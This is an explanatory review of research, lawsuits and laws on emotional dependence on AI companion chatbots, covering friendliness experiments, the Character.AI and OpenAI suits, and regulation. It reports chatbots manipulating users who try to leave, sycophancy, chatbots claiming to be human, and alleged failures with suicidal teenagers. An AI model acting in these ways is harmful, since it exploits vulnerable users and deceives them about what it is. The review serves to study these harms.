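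Wanting did not fade in the same way. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by asking participants each week how sad they felt that their conversations were over. Ratings averaged 6.04 points higher with the friendly chatbots, on a 100-point scale where the overall average was in the 40s. Sadness rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with friendlier chatbots, and most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Those who had used a friendly chatbot also rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

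Because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, these differences are good evidence that friendliness caused more attachment. The differences are modest, though, and feeling a little sad when a pleasant routine ends is much milder than emotional dependence. A behavioural test gave less clear results. At the end, participants could spend a few extra minutes saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Overall, people with friendly chatbots were not significantly more likely to do so than people with cold ones.

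Attachment peaked at the moderate setting of +0.5, and the friendliest chatbot put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. When they tested 100 models from various companies, the typical 2025 release was about as friendly as their chatbot at +0.28, which is closer to the peak than to neutral. More steering also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the attachment may have come from flattery rather than from signs of friendship.

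Compared with the cold chatbots, the friendly ones had no discernible effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. The estimated differences were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, with margins of error narrow enough to make an average effect much larger than 0.1 unlikely. This is strong evidence that friendliness did little to the average person's wellbeing over a month. Because both groups used chatbots, the comparison does not measure the effect of using a chatbot at all.

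### A "number needed to harm" of 23

Kirk and colleagues also tracked each person's ratings over the month. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming.

They calculated a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that for every 23 people who used a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. That is about 4 more people in 100. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28, it implies a rise from roughly 21 people in 100 to 25. The number needed to harm was 11, or about 9 more people in 100, when comparing people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly chatbot to people who discussed politics with a cold one.

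The name makes the result sound worse than it is, because the pattern is not a diagnosis and nobody checked whether these people had trouble stopping or neglected anything else. The classification used only the direction of change, not its size, so it would include a person who became slightly sadder each week and found the chatbot slightly less appealing. The statistical evidence is also borderline, since the p-value of 0.025 is from a one-sided test and would be about 0.05 in the more usual two-sided test. Still, a small shift toward dependence after only four weeks is a reason to run longer studies.

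### Saying goodbye and losing a companion

Some commercial companions try to keep the user talking, whereas researchers' chatbots end the conversation when the session is over. The working paper *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, describes an audit that found emotional manipulation on five major companion apps when users tried to leave. One chatbot said "I exist solely for you, remember?", and another described its character grabbing the user's wrist. In a test on the general public, such messages significantly increased engagement.

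De Freitas argues that chatbots keep users from leaving by seeming hurt, so that users feel they would be abandoning someone who needs help as well as giving up a source of comfort. This is plausible, but people might also stay out of politeness, curiosity or annoyance. Staying longer in a conversation is not the same as being dependent, and showing that one leads to the other would require measuring the same users repeatedly. The audit does show that some companies' products pressure users who try to leave.

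Users' reactions when a companion changes or disappears are more revealing. In early 2023, the company behind Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, and many users felt they had lost the companion they knew. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues compared Reddit posts before and after the change, and did the same for OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion's personality was lost entirely. Users of either product who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health.

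The same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost various things. Users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology on the list, though less than a beloved pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing it than by losing the other technologies, which suggests the feeling is closer to grief than to a customer's frustration. They also felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship in closeness.

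These findings are strong evidence that some people are deeply attached to AI companions. They are weaker evidence of how common this attachment is, because people who post on Reddit about a lost companion are probably among the most attached. Grief also doesn't show that the relationship was harmful, since people grieve for friends who were good for them.

### Attachment or addiction?

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. De Freitas argues that they are attachment relationships in the sense psychologists use for children and parents or for romantic partners. Users seek closeness to the companion, suffer when separated from it, turn to it for comfort and may gain the confidence to do other things, though De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for this gain in confidence is the most tentative. Such attachment can be healthy, and De Freitas thinks the aim should be to prevent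 manipulative or unstable relationships with companions rather than attachment itself.

"Addiction" is a stronger claim because it normally implies that a person has lost some control over their use and continues despite bad consequences. Kirk and colleagues point out that their results differ from established addictions, in which a larger dose usually produces more dependence. In their study, the strongest dose produced some resistance, and they found no discernible harm to health from friendliness. Suh and colleagues cite critics who argue that heavy ChatGPT use should not count as a disorder without clear evidence of distress, lost control and disruption to daily life. Someone who uses a chatbot for hours a day at work may have no problem with it.

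Suh and colleagues' follow-up shows how difficult this is to measure. A year after the 2024 experiment, they surveyed 114 of its participants. People with stronger motives for using AI, including practical ones, later reported more problematic use, and using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than how often people used it. But the researchers measured problematic use only once, so they cannot show that it had grown. Their scale is also based on one that counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety as a sign of a problem, so some overlap with emotional use is inevitable. They left out the items on irritability without access and failed attempts to cut down, two of the clearest signs of addiction, to avoid repeating questions from another part of the survey.

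Researchers could test for addiction better by randomly assigning heavy users of AI companions to stop for a few weeks or continue. They could then see who managed to stop, whether cravings faded, and whether sleep, work and friendships improved. This would resemble Zhao and colleagues' study of a two-week break from AI, but with people who use chatbots for company.

To find out whether companions cause dependence, researchers would have to give them to some new users and not to others, probably for much longer than a month. The trial would also have to be very large. If a companion made one user in 500 seriously dependent, a study the size of the MIT trial would include about two such people, even if everyone in it used the companion. Companies already have enough users for a study of this size. With users' consent, they could also test whether removing emotional pressure at goodbyes makes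 it easier for users to leave.

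## What have the lawsuits and new laws settled?

The lawsuits have not established whether AI companions cause dependence or death. The parties in the best-known case settled before trial, and the main group of suits against OpenAI is still at an early stage. New laws mostly deal with disclosure, suicidal users and children, and few address dependence directly.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

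In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, over the death of her son Sewell Setzer III. *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarizes her allegations. Sewell started using the app in April 2023, aged 14, and talked mostly to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia said he was addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters and felt he had fallen in love with it. He spent more time alone, quit his basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was the cause. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few affectionate messages with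 the chatbot and died by suicide soon after.

Garcia argued that the app was defectively designed and that the company was negligent in releasing it to children and failed to warn families of the danger. Some alleged defects concerned safeguards, such as the lack of age checks. Others concerned how human the chatbots seemed, because they imitated stuttering, showed an ellipsis as if typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Garcia also asked for strict liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

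The company asked the court to dismiss the case. According to the extract from its motion in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), it compared the case to failed suits over music, films and video games, and argued that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive speech. It also argued that product liability law does not apply because Character.AI is a service, and that Garcia had not identified any legal duty the company owed.

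On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible legal claim, so Conway made no finding about why Sewell died. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

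The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, says it is plainly wrong to doubt that chatbot output is speech, because speech is stringing words together. Goldman also thinks the line between an app's defects and its content is illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the court's First Amendment analysis cursory.

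Goldman is probably right about speech, but the distinction between design and content seems more workable than he thinks. A missing age check has nothing to do with what a chatbot writes. Warmth is a harder case, because users experience it through the words. But the Oxford experiment with steering vectors varied a chatbot's friendliness as a single setting, whatever the topic, so a court could treat friendliness as a design choice without objecting to any particular sentence. The First Amendment might still protect that choice, and Goldman thinks it would.

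### What a plaintiff would have to prove

No jury heard Garcia's case. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the Florida court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. The companies did not disclose the terms. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

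A settlement doesn't establish whether a chatbot caused harm. Companies settle strong cases against them, but they also settle weak ones to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or having to hand over internal documents. Families may settle to spare themselves a trial.

At trial, Garcia would have had to show that the app was defective or the company careless, and that this more likely than not contributed substantially to her son's death. Even under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, she would have had to prove causation. For the failure-to-warn claim, she would also have had to show that a warning would have changed what happened. She said that with a warning she would have kept Sewell off the app. She would probably also have had to show that his suicide was foreseeable, because courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that can end a defendant's responsibility.

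The evidence on causation could have supported either side. Sewell's decline followed his first use of the app, which fits Garcia's account. But a teenager who was becoming depressed for other reasons might also have withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot, which would be the selection effect discussed earlier in a single person. Dated chat logs, school records and testimony from people who knew him could have helped a jury decide between these explanations.

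Research on large groups would have helped less. Experiments show that a chatbot's design affects attachment, and the International AI Safety Report found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. Neither finding shows whether a chatbot caused one boy's death, since a product that does little harm on average could still have caused it.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

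Matthew and Maria Raine extended these arguments to a general-purpose chatbot when they sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They argue that ChatGPT was not as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes this common legal test for a defective product.

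OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible. In its formal answer in November 2025, the company said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had misused the product by getting around its safeguards. The first point directly challenges the claim of causation. The second is a limited defence, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then give a dangerous reply a few messages later.

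In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined the Raine case with 11 others for joint management (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported this and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused the cases until a new judge took over. By August, that judge had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The defendants now include Microsoft.

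The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that foster dependence. They point to its memory for intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, encouragement to keep talking and constant availability, which they say can replace human relationships. They also allege that ChatGPT often fails to recognise acute distress or delusions, or responds to them badly.

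Proving that ChatGPT failed someone in a crisis takes different evidence from proving that it harmed them through dependence. A failure in a crisis may be visible in one night's transcript, even if the person had hardly used ChatGPT before. The Raines say that OpenAI has technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. A jury could accept that claim without deciding whether Adam was dependent on the chatbot. To prove harm from dependence, a plaintiff would have to show that ChatGPT's design made the person dependent and that the dependence led to the injury. A claim about a crisis failure therefore looks easier to win, but a verdict based on it would settle little about companionship.

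Suits by state governments are a third route. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had already sued in June. The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the public that its products were safe. The states also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tries to make users dependent. Consumer-protection law generally lets a state win by proving that a company misled people, without proving that the product caused a particular person's death. A state could therefore win without settling the scientific question of whether chatbots cause harm.

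Private plaintiffs filed more suits against OpenAI that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Those cases will probably join the coordinated proceeding.

Social media litigation suggests that juries may be receptive to claims against chatbot companies. In March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California held social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Plaintiffs suing chatbot companies could have at least one added advantage, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, whereas most of what people see on social media comes from other users.

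### What happened to Character.AI

In October 2025, while the families' lawsuits were still pending, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters and introduce age checks. Lawyers for the families worried about how the company would enforce the ban and how suddenly losing access would affect teenagers who had become dependent. Data on how those teenagers fared would be valuable evidence about dependence, and the company holds the records of their app use.

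In 2026, after the ban, Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The state claims that Character.AI's design elicits emotional attachment and exposed minors to harm.

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind down the platform if no bid allowed it to continue. Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for some of the assets. On 4 November the court approved rules for the auction, which the company published in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

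Character.ai announced on 2 December that an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform with a bid worth over $32 million and planned to keep the platform running. Disney won a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for its original $20 million. The sales still need the court's approval, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the hearing dates as 7 and 8 December.

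Legal pressure clearly contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. Its finances were poor in any case. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, puts its losses at $8 million to $9 million a month and the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million. Together with Disney's payment, that cash would cover about five months of losses. The loss figure does not separate legal costs from the cost of running the models, and the settlement terms are secret. The company had also lost its founders to Google in 2024 and then barred teenagers from its main feature.

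The sale raised another problem, because people had told these chatbots very private things. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The final terms transfer adults' accounts and chat histories to the buyer so those users can keep using the app, but exclude all accounts and data of under-18s.

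### Disclosure and crisis rules

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. They must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, has a similar crisis requirement, and requires disclosure where a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

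The main objection to disclosure is that most users already know their companions are software. Replika users knew this, and many grieved for their companions anyway. Most people also won't see the three-hour reminders, since few regular users of companion apps talk for even an hour at a time.

The crisis rules have a more direct purpose, and the lawsuits suggest why they are needed. But they depend on detecting who is at risk. A system that is too sensitive will send helpline numbers to people who merely feel sad, and some may stop confiding in it, while a less sensitive one will miss people in danger. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they make, but these counts won't show whether the procedures prevent deaths. Nobody has yet shown that either state's law reduces harm.

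### Rules for minors

The GUARD Act, a bill that US senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for under-18s and require companies to verify users' ages. A ban would do more for children than a reminder, but teenagers who benefit from companions would lose them, and adults would have to prove their age too, which threatens their privacy. Goldman argued in 2025 that the First Amendment rules out compulsory age checks online. The Supreme Court has since upheld a Texas law requiring them for pornographic sites, so the First Amendment does not rule out all such checks, though companion apps are a different kind of speech. The bill is still a proposal, so its effects can't be measured.

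The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, is still gathering information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry covers design as well as safeguards and could reveal internal data that researchers lack, but it does not require any company to change its product.

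Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika from processing Italians' data in 2023, partly because of risks to children, and later fined its maker €5 million. The fine was for privacy violations, including a lack of effective age checks, so the authority did not need evidence that Replika had made anyone dependent.

### Rules on dependence

An early version of California's SB 243 would have barred companion apps from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, as slot machines do, but legislators removed the ban before passing the bill.

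The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing dependence. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as a user's age, in ways that distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A companion that pressures lonely users not to leave might fall under this ban, but showing significant harm raises the same causation problem that plaintiffs face in court. From August 2026 the Act also requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI. That rule doesn't depend on proof of harm, but it has the same limits as New York's.

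The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 address emotional dependence most directly. They would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce addiction. Providers would also have to assess users' dependence, step in when it becomes extreme, remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. The last requirement would target chatbots that manipulate users who try to say goodbye, and a regulator could check it by trying to end a conversation.

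The duty to assess dependence is much harder to justify. Researchers disagree on how to measure it, and a company would have to monitor people's most intimate conversations to try. A regulator could first test the narrower rule on easy exits by having some apps introduce them before others, then comparing how long people stay and how they feel a few months later.
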